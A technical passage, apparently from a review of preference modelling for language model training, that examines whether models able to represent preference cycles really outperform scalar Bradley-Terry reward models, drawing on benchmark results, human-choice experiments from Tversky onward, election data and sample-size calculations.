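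The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether a model rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Comparing two correct answers with the same two incorrect answers creates a loop of four comparisons, but the correct answer is preferred in each, so the loop is not a preference cycle.

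Ties therefore tests whether a model treats equally good answers as nearly equal. A scalar reward model can do this by giving "red" and "green" similar scores. A 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from Malik and colleagues scored 88.3 on the domain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* nevertheless presents its hybrid model's results on Ties as evidence that the model handles complex preferences better. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama base, the hybrid scored 74.51% and the Bradley-Terry model 73.53%, a difference of one prompt out of 102.

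### Where the training labels came from

The data used to train these models contained no cycles either. Both papers trained their preference models on versions of a public collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The original version has 81,973 pairs from four sources.

| Source | Pairs | How the winner was determined |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM scored five responses, and the highest beat the lowest |
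| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 labelled pairs in which the losing response contains specific errors |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People rated each response, and the more helpful one won |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Refusals won on harmful prompts, and compliant answers won on harmless ones |

Scores from ArmoRM, the scalar reward model that also labelled the data for Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, determined the winner in 73% of the pairs. In another 17%, the winner depended on a helpfulness rating or on whether the response was a refusal. About 90% of the labels therefore came from a procedure that gives each response a single value. WildGuardMix has several refusals and several compliant answers for most prompts, so its pairs could form loops, but for any given prompt, either the refusals win every pair or the compliant answers do.

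A General Preference Model trained on this collection may still produce cycles when it compares new responses. But it can't have learned them from cycles in the labels, so there is little reason to think they match anyone's preferences.

### The reported scores and what could explain them

The table shows average accuracy for each type of preference model. For the two models that can represent cycles, it shows the accuracy at the best-performing vector size tested in each paper.

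| Benchmark, paper and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested |
| RewardBench, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Gemma 2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Llama 8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
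| RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Llama 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

Zhang and colleagues report the largest gain, 7.44 points, with Gemma. Most of it disappeared when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison with the same base model and nearly the same procedure. With two coordinates, the General Preference Model scored about the same in both papers, 80.33 and 80.99. The Bradley-Terry model scored almost five points higher the second time, which reduced the gap between the two models from 5.48 points to 1.23. The original baseline was probably poorly trained, possibly because of a scaling factor. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* multiplies every model's scores by ten before calculating the training loss, whereas Zhang and colleagues list this factor only for the General Preference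 Model.

Limited capacity may also have contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the lead shrinks from 7.44 points with the 2-billion-parameter base to 1.34 with the 8-billion-parameter one. There was less room to improve at the larger size, but the share of errors removed also fell, from 30% to 14%. A larger scalar model is no better at representing cycles than a small one, so the lead shouldn't shrink if it came from cycles, though it might if it came from giving a small model more flexibility. In one of their ablations, some small models did better without a limit on the length of their vectors, and Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the extra freedom helped those models use their limited capacity.

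Both new models also have components that a plain reward model lacks. One is a gate, a small network that uses the prompt to weight each part of the vector. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* replaced the gate with a constant, the hybrid's average on RewardBench 2 with Gemma fell from 57.63 to 56.49. That removed two thirds of its lead over Bradley-Terry, although the model could still represent cycles.

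The vectors can act as a second reward. The hybrid's "cyclic" part is purely cyclic only if its vectors average to zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* measured the average for one trained model and found roughly (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53. The length would be zero if the vectors cancelled out and one if they were all identical. The paper acknowledges that this part of the model may capture transitive information.

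Another possible explanation is that the preferences are transitive but not additive, because a pairwise model can fit such preferences better than a Bradley-Terry model can. This seems less likely to matter here, since most of the training labels came from scores, with no randomness in which response won. Still, a method can beat standard Bradley-Terry training without giving up scalar scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, and propose training it as an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response won.

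The remaining differences are small enough for chance to matter. The RewardBench 2 average weights all six domains equally, so one Ties prompt counts for almost five times as much as one factual accuracy prompt. Treating the prompts in each domain as a random sample gives each model's average a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. Models tested on the same prompts share some of this error, which makes the gap between them more reliable, but the hybrid leads Bradley-Terry by only 1.70 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. With Llama, the hybrid gives 18 more correct answers than Bradley-Terry on factual accuracy and eight fewer on mathematics.

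Other training choices have much larger effects. Malik and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as Bradley-Terry reward models on the same data mixture. The base version averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, and the instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8. The highest score they reported was 84.1, by Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A Bradley-Terry model that scores 70 is therefore clearly held back by something other than its inability to represent cycles.

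### Scores against a fixed opponent

Preference models are usually used to train language models, so both papers also test the resulting language models. Both use AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds Arena-Hard. All three benchmarks use a language model as judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins. A length-controlled version corrects for judges' tendency to favor longer answers. Arena-Hard uses more difficult prompts and compares answers with those from an early version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the answers in a two-turn conversation without comparing them with another model's, and the score is the average grade.

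Each benchmark gives a language model a single score, so the results always form a ranking. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model only with a fixed opponent, which gives the comparisons the same star shape as those in RewardBench 2. Suppose model A beats model B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of their contests. Their win rates against GPT-4-Turbo might be 42%, 41% and 40%, and a leaderboard would list them in that order. The scores would hide any cycles in the judge's preferences in the same way.

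Scoring against a fixed opponent can even put a Nash policy at a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper scores 100% and one who plays the Nash policy scores 50%. But the first player would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors. Nash learning optimizes performance against the worst-case opponent, while AlpacaEval measures performance against one particular opponent. As the second section showed, these objectives coincide when a scalar reward describes the judge's preferences. They can conflict when the preferences are cyclic, which is the case Nash methods are meant for.

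These benchmarks are still useful for measuring general quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that GPT-4o-mini, its judge for AlpacaEval, agreed with a human annotator on 442 of 500 pairs of answers. But the scores depend heavily on the judge, so only scores from the same judge can be compared directly. One of Zhang and colleagues' models, trained with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry oracle, had a length-controlled win rate of 42.55% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 63.71% with GPT-4o-mini.

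### Keeping the algorithm and changing the oracle

Zhang and colleagues varied the oracle, unlike the experiments on Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization discussed in the third section. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with SPPO, the self-play method described in that section, using preferences from either a Bradley-Terry model or a General Preference Model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reported a similar comparison in 2026 that also included its hybrid. The table gives the AlpacaEval results after the third round. GPT-4-Turbo judged Zhang and colleagues' models, and GPT-4o-mini judged the others.

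| Paper and size of oracle | Oracle | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 42.12 | 40.01 | 2,136 |
| | General Preference Model | 45.61 | 36.06 | 2,498 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 40.92 | 42.55 | 1,948 |
| | General Preference Model | 41.64 | 39.45 | 2,385 |
| *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2B | Bradley-Terry | 41.78 | 40.08 | 2,049 |
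| | General Preference Model | 43.16 | 40.25 | 2,168 |
| | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 46.99 | 43.00 | 2,191 |
| *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 43.97 | 40.56 | 2,165 |
| | General Preference Model | 45.36 | 41.14 | 2,210 |
| | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 46.30 | 40.62 | 2,245 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates, which favour the General Preference Model. With the 8-billion-parameter oracles, it led by 0.72 points on raw win rate but trailed by 3.10 points on length-controlled win rate, and its answers were 22% longer. Across three rounds, two oracle sizes and two training algorithms, the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate and the longer answers in all twelve comparisons, but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two.

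Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers. A simpler possibility is that it favours longer answers more strongly than the Bradley-Terry model does, and that the judge also favours them. When they corrected for length in training, using the smaller oracles for one round, the length-controlled win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% for the General Preference Model and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry.

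In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, the General Preference Model had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate than Bradley-Terry, reversing the earlier result. The hybrid was clearly better than both models with the smaller oracles, but with the larger ones its length-controlled win rate was nearly the same as Bradley-Terry's.

On the other two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the hybrid scored highest after three rounds with both sizes of oracle, while the General Preference Model scored lowest in three of the four comparisons. With the larger oracles, the Arena-Hard scores were 43.7 for Bradley-Terry, 41.2 for the General Preference Model and 44.6 for the hybrid. The MT-Bench scores, in the same order, were 7.99, 7.55 and 8.21. The exception was Arena-Hard with the smaller oracles, where the General Preference Model beat Bradley-Terry by 42.1 to 40.9. If the ability to represent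 cycles explained the hybrid's lead, the General Preference Model should have beaten Bradley-Terry more consistently. The hybrid adds an ordinary scalar reward to the General Preference Model, so its advantage over that model is evidence that a scalar reward is useful.

Each comparison in these experiments used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, so apart from chance any difference must come from the oracle. But besides their ability to represent cycles, the oracles differ in accuracy and in how much they favour length. They may also differ in how confident their predictions are. SPPO changes a response's probability more when its estimated win rate is further from one half, so a more confident oracle moves the policy further from its starting point in the same number of rounds.

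It is also unclear how many cycles the oracles produced. SPPO samples five responses to each prompt and averages each response's win rate against the sample. Five responses contain ten groups of three, so it is easy to count how many of those groups form a cycle. If that number is close to zero, cycles can't explain the differences in the table.

The best results in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* combine the hybrid with a new algorithm, DSPPO, which changes the oracle from round to round. In round t, it uses the score

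(1 + λ/√t) × (scalar part) + (1 − λ/√t) × (vector part)

where λ is 1 in the main experiments. This combination reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% with the smaller oracle, compared with 40.08% for SPPO with Bradley-Terry. That comparison changes both the algorithm and the oracle, so it can't show which of them was responsible.

The formula also gives the vector part little weight. In the first round its weight is zero, so the oracle is then a scalar reward model with its rewards doubled. By the third and last round, the weights are about 1.58 for the scalar part and 0.42 for the vector part. Setting λ to −1 reverses the schedule, so training starts with the vector part alone. With the larger oracle, this lowered the final length-controlled win rate from 41.90% to 38.66%.

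The first round therefore roughly tests what the vector part adds, since plain SPPO used the complete hybrid oracle in that round and DSPPO used only its scalar part. With the larger oracle, training on the scalar part alone gave higher scores on both AlpacaEval measures, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. With the smaller one, it gave a higher length-controlled win rate but lower scores on the other three measures. The doubled rewards complicate the comparison, but removing the only part of the oracle that could represent a cycle did not consistently lower scores.

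## Human comparison data and the search for stable cycles

The claim that handling cycles makes a model better for its users needs evidence that people's preferences contain cycles, and that the same cycles recur when the experiment is repeated. Higher benchmark scores don't provide this evidence. Psychologists have looked for cycles in individual choices since the 1950s, and political scientists have looked for them in electorates. Both found that cycles are uncommon, although psychologists still dispute how uncommon. There is much less direct evidence about cycles in people's preferences between language model responses.

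### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky designed five gambles, a to e, to elicit cyclic preferences. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chance only as the shaded part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Someone who follows that rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

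Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose initial choices roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times. The table shows how often one participant chose the row gamble over the column gamble.

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This participant usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose gamble e over gamble a in 85% of their comparisons. Six of the eight participants had a cycle in their majority choices, and five of the six cycles were significant under Tversky's statistical test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

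Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were. His results depended on the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Among the 15 students who passed the screening, 31% of triples were circular, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences and random variation.

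Tversky also explained how careful people could produce cycles. Someone who gives each option an overall score and compares the scores can't produce one, but people may instead compare two options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more attributes, this method guarantees transitive choices only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. If small differences count for almost nothing, as in the gambles, cycles can appear. Annotators who see two responses side by side could plausibly work this way, comparing accuracy, then tone, and so on.

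### Changes of mind and mistakes

A person's choices can also form a cycle because the person's preferences change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an adviser who teaches in a different building each day and meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two proposed places is nearer. Each day she ranks the three possible places by distance, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices match those of the three-person group in the first section, with days in place of people.

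Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a mixture of rankings could explain the data. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so in a mixture their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. For the participant in the table, the proportions of choices for a over c, c over e and e over a add up to 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, that sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so the excess could easily be chance. By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly had intransitive preferences, and another was borderline.

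Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. One student violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets. They also reanalysed 107 sets of group data and found four significant violations, about as many as a 5% false-positive rate would produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise explains cycles in language models' own choices as mixtures of rankings.

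These findings are less informative about training language models than about psychology. Nash learning uses preferences averaged over people and occasions, and those averages can form a cycle even if every person has a consistent ranking on every occasion. In a cycle of three options with 55% majorities, the three probabilities add up to only 1.65, so the cycle would pass Regenwetter and colleagues' test however much data they collected.

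When a cycle comes from a mixture of rankings, finding out which ranking applies may be a simpler remedy than Nash learning. If the student asked the adviser where she was teaching, he could propose the nearest place every time, whereas choosing at random would give her first choice only a third of the time. Similarly, a language model that knows enough about the user's situation may have no cycle to handle.

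Mistakes can produce cycles too. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) estimated how often people make mistakes by asking every question twice. If a person makes a mistake with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of answers change, the error rate is 20%. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. On gambles a, c and e, ten students in the first group and two in the second gave the same cycle both times. After allowing for mistakes, they estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second truly had cyclic preferences. In both groups, the majority choices had no cycle and ranked the gambles by the chance of winning.

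Cycles were more common in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), which used gambles resembling the nontransitive dice in the second section. For example, gamble X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed during the study.

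*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Tversky's experiment and four replications. Bayesian analyses of those studies found strong evidence of cycles in the majority choices of over 20% of participants. Some of the studies selected participants who seemed likely to produce cycles, which would raise that figure. Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences range from about 1% to about a third, and even the low estimates come from gambles that researchers designed to cause cycles.

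Individual cycles also may not produce a group cycle, because they can run in opposite directions. In an earlier study of 100 people with the same type of gambles, Birnbaum estimated that 11% of preference patterns were cycles in the direction one theory predicted and 18% were cycles in the other direction. If the remaining 71% split evenly on every pair, the majority preferences would form a cycle, but each majority would be only 53.5%. Modest agreement among the remaining 71% would remove the cycle.

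### Cycles in elections

Elections provide the best evidence on how often majorities form cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and worked out the majority preference for every pair. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when they reweighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups. Four other elections had a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the lower-ranked options.

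Actual ballots show a similar pattern. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far* reports that every one of these ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but its analysis uses published records of each voter's rankings. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, also found a Condorcet winner in most of their 7,582 "elections". Their data are less relevant to human preferences because most of the "votes" are sports results, music charts or statistical indicators.

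Political preferences may be unusually free of cycles. If voters and parties can all be placed on a line from left to right, and voters prefer the parties closest to them, the party closest to the middle voter beats every other party, so there is always a Condorcet winner. Preferences between language model responses could work like this if the responses differed mainly in length. Answers to a moral question can differ in many unrelated ways, which leaves more room for cycles.

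Barbaro and Kurella's rankings can reveal a cycle in the majority's preferences but never in an individual's, because ratings always put a person's options in order. Direct comparisons can reveal both, but they are more prone to accidental cycles. With three options and many people, majority preferences form a cycle about 9% of the time if each person ranks the options at random, and 25% of the time if each person judges every pair separately at random.

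### Telling stable cycles from chance

If people are evenly divided on every pair, each majority is a coin flip, so the three majorities form a cycle 25% of the time no matter how many judgments are collected. Close but transitive preferences can also look cyclic in a small sample. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. With 25 judgments on each pair, the observed majorities form a cycle about 15% of the time.

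The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a quick way to count cycles in 1940. They called a cycle of three a circular triad. When one judge has compared all pairs of n responses once, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all responses

where w is the number of comparisons a response won. The first term is the total number of triples. Every transitive triple has exactly one response that beats the other two, so the second term counts the transitive triples. With five responses that won 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, there are ten triples, of which eight are transitive and two circular. Random choices would average 2.5 circular triads.

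A count is meaningful only when compared with that chance baseline. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, tests whether transitive results occur more often than the six times in eight expected by chance. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" to measure the quality of a ranking. This is a sensible check on data, but indifference can produce a high ratio as easily as stable cycles can.

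Regenwetter and colleagues' replication illustrates the problem. Each student made 20 rounds of choices with five gambles, giving 200 triples per set, of which about 50 would be circular if the student chose at random. One student produced 55 circular triads in one set without significantly violating the limit, while the student who did violate it produced 29 and 46. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, similarly criticise a brain-imaging study for identifying intransitive people using an index not based on a statistical model of choice.

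Tests of stochastic transitivity use the probabilities instead of counting cycles. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms, sets out the usual three levels:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as in the closer of the other two contests.
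- Strong stochastic transitivity, which the second section introduced, requires the same for the more one-sided contest.

Only a failure of the weak condition is a preference cycle. Tversky tested this condition using the standard chi-squared distribution, which doesn't apply to conditions that are inequalities. When other researchers corrected the error in 1985, they found only one significant violation among his eight participants, although Ranyard and colleagues report that more accurate methods find three.

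The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all three conditions. For three responses, the second section's log-odds condition is easy to test. With n responses and data on every pair, the model imposes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such restrictions, which a likelihood-ratio test can check together. But rejecting the model doesn't establish a cycle. With 400 judgments per pair, the second section's transitive example of 60%, 70% and 65% would typically miss the condition by about 3.5 standard errors, so the test would reject the model.

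### How many judgments a test needs

The simplest way to confirm a cycle named in advance, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is to test each pair separately and accept the cycle only if all three tests succeed. Each is a one-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether the share preferring the first option exceeds one half. This method needs no correction for running three tests, because if the cycle is false, at least one pair lacks the required majority, and that pair passes its test at most about 5% of the time.

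If the true majority on each pair is p, the number of judgments needed per pair is approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + z × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here z is 0.842 for an 80% chance of success on a single pair. An 80% chance of success on all three pairs requires a 92.8% chance on each, for which z is 1.463.

| True majority on each pair | Judgments per pair for 80% power on each pair | Judgments per pair for 80% power on all three together |
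|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,860 | 6,030 |
| 55% | 620 | 960 |
| 60% | 150 | 240 |
| 67% | 55 | 80 |

With majorities of 55%, 620 judgments per pair give each pairwise test about an 80% chance of detecting the majority, but only about a 51% chance (0.8³) of confirming the whole cycle. Raising the chance for the whole cycle to 80% takes about 960 judgments per pair, or roughly 2,900 in total, for one prompt and three responses.

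These figures assume independent judgments, ideally each from a different person. If each person judges the same pair five times and those answers have a correlation of 0.5, 960 judgments carry only as much information as 320 independent ones. Studying an individual's cycles, however, requires many judgments from the same person.

Searching for a cycle takes far more data than confirming one. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and each triple could form a cycle in either direction, which makes 240 possible cycles. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by 240, so each test would have to be significant at about the 0.02% level. With majorities of 55%, this raises the requirement to about 2,490 judgments per pair, or 112,000 for all 45 pairs.

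Researchers can use fewer judgments by searching for cycles in one set and testing the most promising cycle in a new set. The test then needs only the 960 judgments per pair required for a single named cycle. If researchers test several candidates, the correction applies only to that smaller number. The second sample should be large enough to detect smaller majorities than the first one showed, because the cycle that looks strongest in a search usually looks that strong partly by chance.

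### Human judgments of language model responses

A direct test on language model responses needs at least three responses to the same prompt and enough people judging each of the three pairs. It also needs an anonymous code for each annotator, so that researchers can distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

Several public datasets come close in some respects. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain ratings or comparisons of responses, and MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has several people judge each pair. PRISM, led from the University of Oxford, recruited participants from 75 countries, and Meta's Community Alignment recruited them from five. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public. The table shows what people did for each one.

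| Dataset | What people did | Obstacle to finding a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Rated or compared two responses per prompt | No third response |
| MultiPref | Compared pairs, with four people per pair | Four judgments are too few to establish a majority |
| PRISM | Scored up to four responses to their own prompt | Each person's scores form a ranking, and prompts differ between people |
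| Community Alignment | Chose the best of four responses | Nobody compared the losing responses with each other |
| Chatbot Arena | Voted between two responses to their own prompt | Usually one pair and one vote per prompt |

In Community Alignment, many people judged some of the same prompts. But if each choice counts as a win over the three other responses, A beats B whenever more people chose A than B. This ranks the responses by number of votes, so the majorities can't form a cycle even if the voters' full preferences do. OpenAssistant's annotators ranked all the responses to a prompt, which would allow the same calculation as the election surveys. But each prompt has only a few annotators, and small panels can produce cycles that the population doesn't have, as the second section explained in discussing *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

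Zhang and colleagues' cyclic dataset doesn't fill the gap, because no person made the comparisons in it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that single votes from unidentified people also can't be used to sort users into groups with similar preferences. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The population could consist of three equal groups with consistent rankings, as in the first section. Or two thirds of people could each have this cycle in their own preferences, while the other third have the reverse cycle. Both populations would produce the same votes and the same Nash policy. But a personalised model could give everyone in the first population their favourite response, while nobody in the second has a favourite.

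Gölz and colleagues also give a reason to use Nash learning that doesn't depend on cycles. They assume that each user has a numerical utility for every response and chooses between responses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. They evaluate a method by the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. For large β, this ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning, which is the best possible guarantee when each user provides one comparison. For standard RLHF it is at least about β, and with a limit on KL divergence it can grow exponentially with β. These worst-case results don't measure how much a typical population would gain, but they suggest that disagreement between users could justify Nash learning even if cycles are rare.

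### Curation that can remove cycles

Developers often clean preference data before training on it, which can remove evidence of cycles. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. They had people check a small part of the data and relied on language model judges and two Bradley-Terry reward models for the rest. One reward model, called "gold", was trained only on labels that people had checked, and the other was the best model from earlier rounds. In one step, they accepted a label if it agreed with the best model and otherwise let the judges decide. In another, they kept a label only if it agreed with the gold model and with either the judges or the best model. They also experimented with reversing discarded labels and adding them back to the training data.

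This procedure checks one pair at a time and doesn't look for cycles, but labels that all agree with one scalar reward model can't form a cycle. If the labels rank A over B, B over C and C over A, at least one label conflicts with the gold reward model, and the second step discards it. Reversing that label turns the cycle into a ranking. A cycle could remain after the first step if the language model judges upheld the label that the reward model had rejected.

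Most prompts in such collections probably have only one pair of responses, so the filter would have few complete cycles to remove. It could still erase the kind of hidden cycle described in the previous section, in which people prefer short answers to medium ones, medium to long, and long to short. A reward model that favours shorter answers would agree with two thirds of those labels. If the filter discarded the rest, a pairwise model trained on the remaining data would learn a simple preference for shorter answers. Filtering can also make a 55% majority look unanimous by removing the labels of the 45% who disagreed.

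Liu and colleagues have good evidence that most of the labels they removed were mistakes. Reversing those labels and adding them back raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. However, benchmarks like those in the previous section would not detect the loss of a genuine cycle. So if a pairwise model fails to beat a scalar one after training on filtered data, that is weak evidence that the original preferences were transitive. To test whether they were, researchers would need the original labels, including the discarded ones, and new human judgments on any triples that appeared circular.

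## Pairwise preference models and language-model judges as oracles

Few human datasets have enough votes on three or more responses to the same prompt, so developers who want an oracle that can express cycles usually use another model, either a small network trained on preference pairs or a large language model instructed to judge. Researchers have measured how often some judges produce cycles, and most of the rates are low. Ties and sensitivity to response order account for many of the apparent cycles.

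### Reading two responses together

A pairwise oracle receives the prompt and both responses in one input, so the features that decide the comparison can change from pair to pair. For example, an oracle might pick the more accurate response if the accuracy ratings differ by at least two points, and the clearer one otherwise.

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 |
| Response B | 2 | 2 |
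| Response C | 1 | 3 |

A judge whose criterion depends on the pair being compared might prefer response B to A and C to B for clarity, but A to C for accuracy. Tversky expected his participants to follow a similar rule when choosing between gambles. A network that reads both responses together can learn this rule, but no scalar reward model can represent it.

The same network can also learn to compare two scores, and it is unlikely to learn anything else from training data that fit a ranking. Even the rule above produces no cycle among responses whose accuracy ratings are within one point of each other, because clarity then decides every pair. The number of cycles in a training run therefore depends on which responses the policy generates, and these change as the policy improves.

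Pairwise oracles can also favour whichever response comes first. Suppose the log-odds that A beats B are d without this bias, and the response in first position gets a bonus of b. If the experimenter asks in both orders and averages the results, then

P(A beats B) = ½σ(d + b) + ½σ(d − b)

This average is above one half exactly when d is positive, whatever b is. If d is a difference between two scores, averaging removes every cycle the bonus could cause, even if the bonus varies between pairs. But a large bonus pulls the average towards one half. With d = 1, the probability is 73% without a bonus and only 52% with b = 4. If the experimenter instead asks once per pair in a random order, and the first response always wins, the three pairs among three responses form a cycle 25% of the time.

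When an oracle sees only two responses, a third cannot affect how it ranks them. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked two Llama 3 models to rank three responses at a time, then replaced one of the three. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Similarly, the 2026 survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that when pairwise preferences are used as the payoff of a game, adding exact duplicates of a response does not change the solution. Pairwise oracles can therefore be useful even when preferences contain no cycles.

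### Training with pairwise oracles

Several Nash methods have used pairwise oracles. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines its oracle as a function of a prompt and two responses, and approximates it with a model from a set of candidate preference models. In the original SPPO experiments, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preferences from PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters. Newer versions of the policy beat older ones when PairRM was the judge, but performance on a separate set of tests that included mathematics and truthfulness fell after the first or second round. Continued wins under the training oracle therefore did not mean the model was improving in general.

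The most informative comparison comes from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced INPO. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with either INPO or iterative DPO, using either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a pairwise preference model as the oracle.

| Algorithm | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
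|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 30.6 | 8.28 |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry | 37.5 | 34.0 | 8.37 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 41.5 | 38.3 | 8.35 |

With the Bradley-Terry oracle, INPO led DPO by 9.2 points on AlpacaEval and 9.8 on Arena-Hard, even though that oracle could not produce preference cycles. If INPO's ability to handle cycles mattered, its lead should have grown with the pairwise oracle. The lead grew to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval but shrank to 7.7 on Arena-Hard and from 0.15 to 0.07 on MT-Bench.

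The pairwise oracle also raised DPO's Arena-Hard score by 6.4 points, more than it raised INPO's. DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so this gain probably came from more accurate labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise models predict preferences more accurately than Bradley-Terry reward models do.

### Nash Prox on a language model

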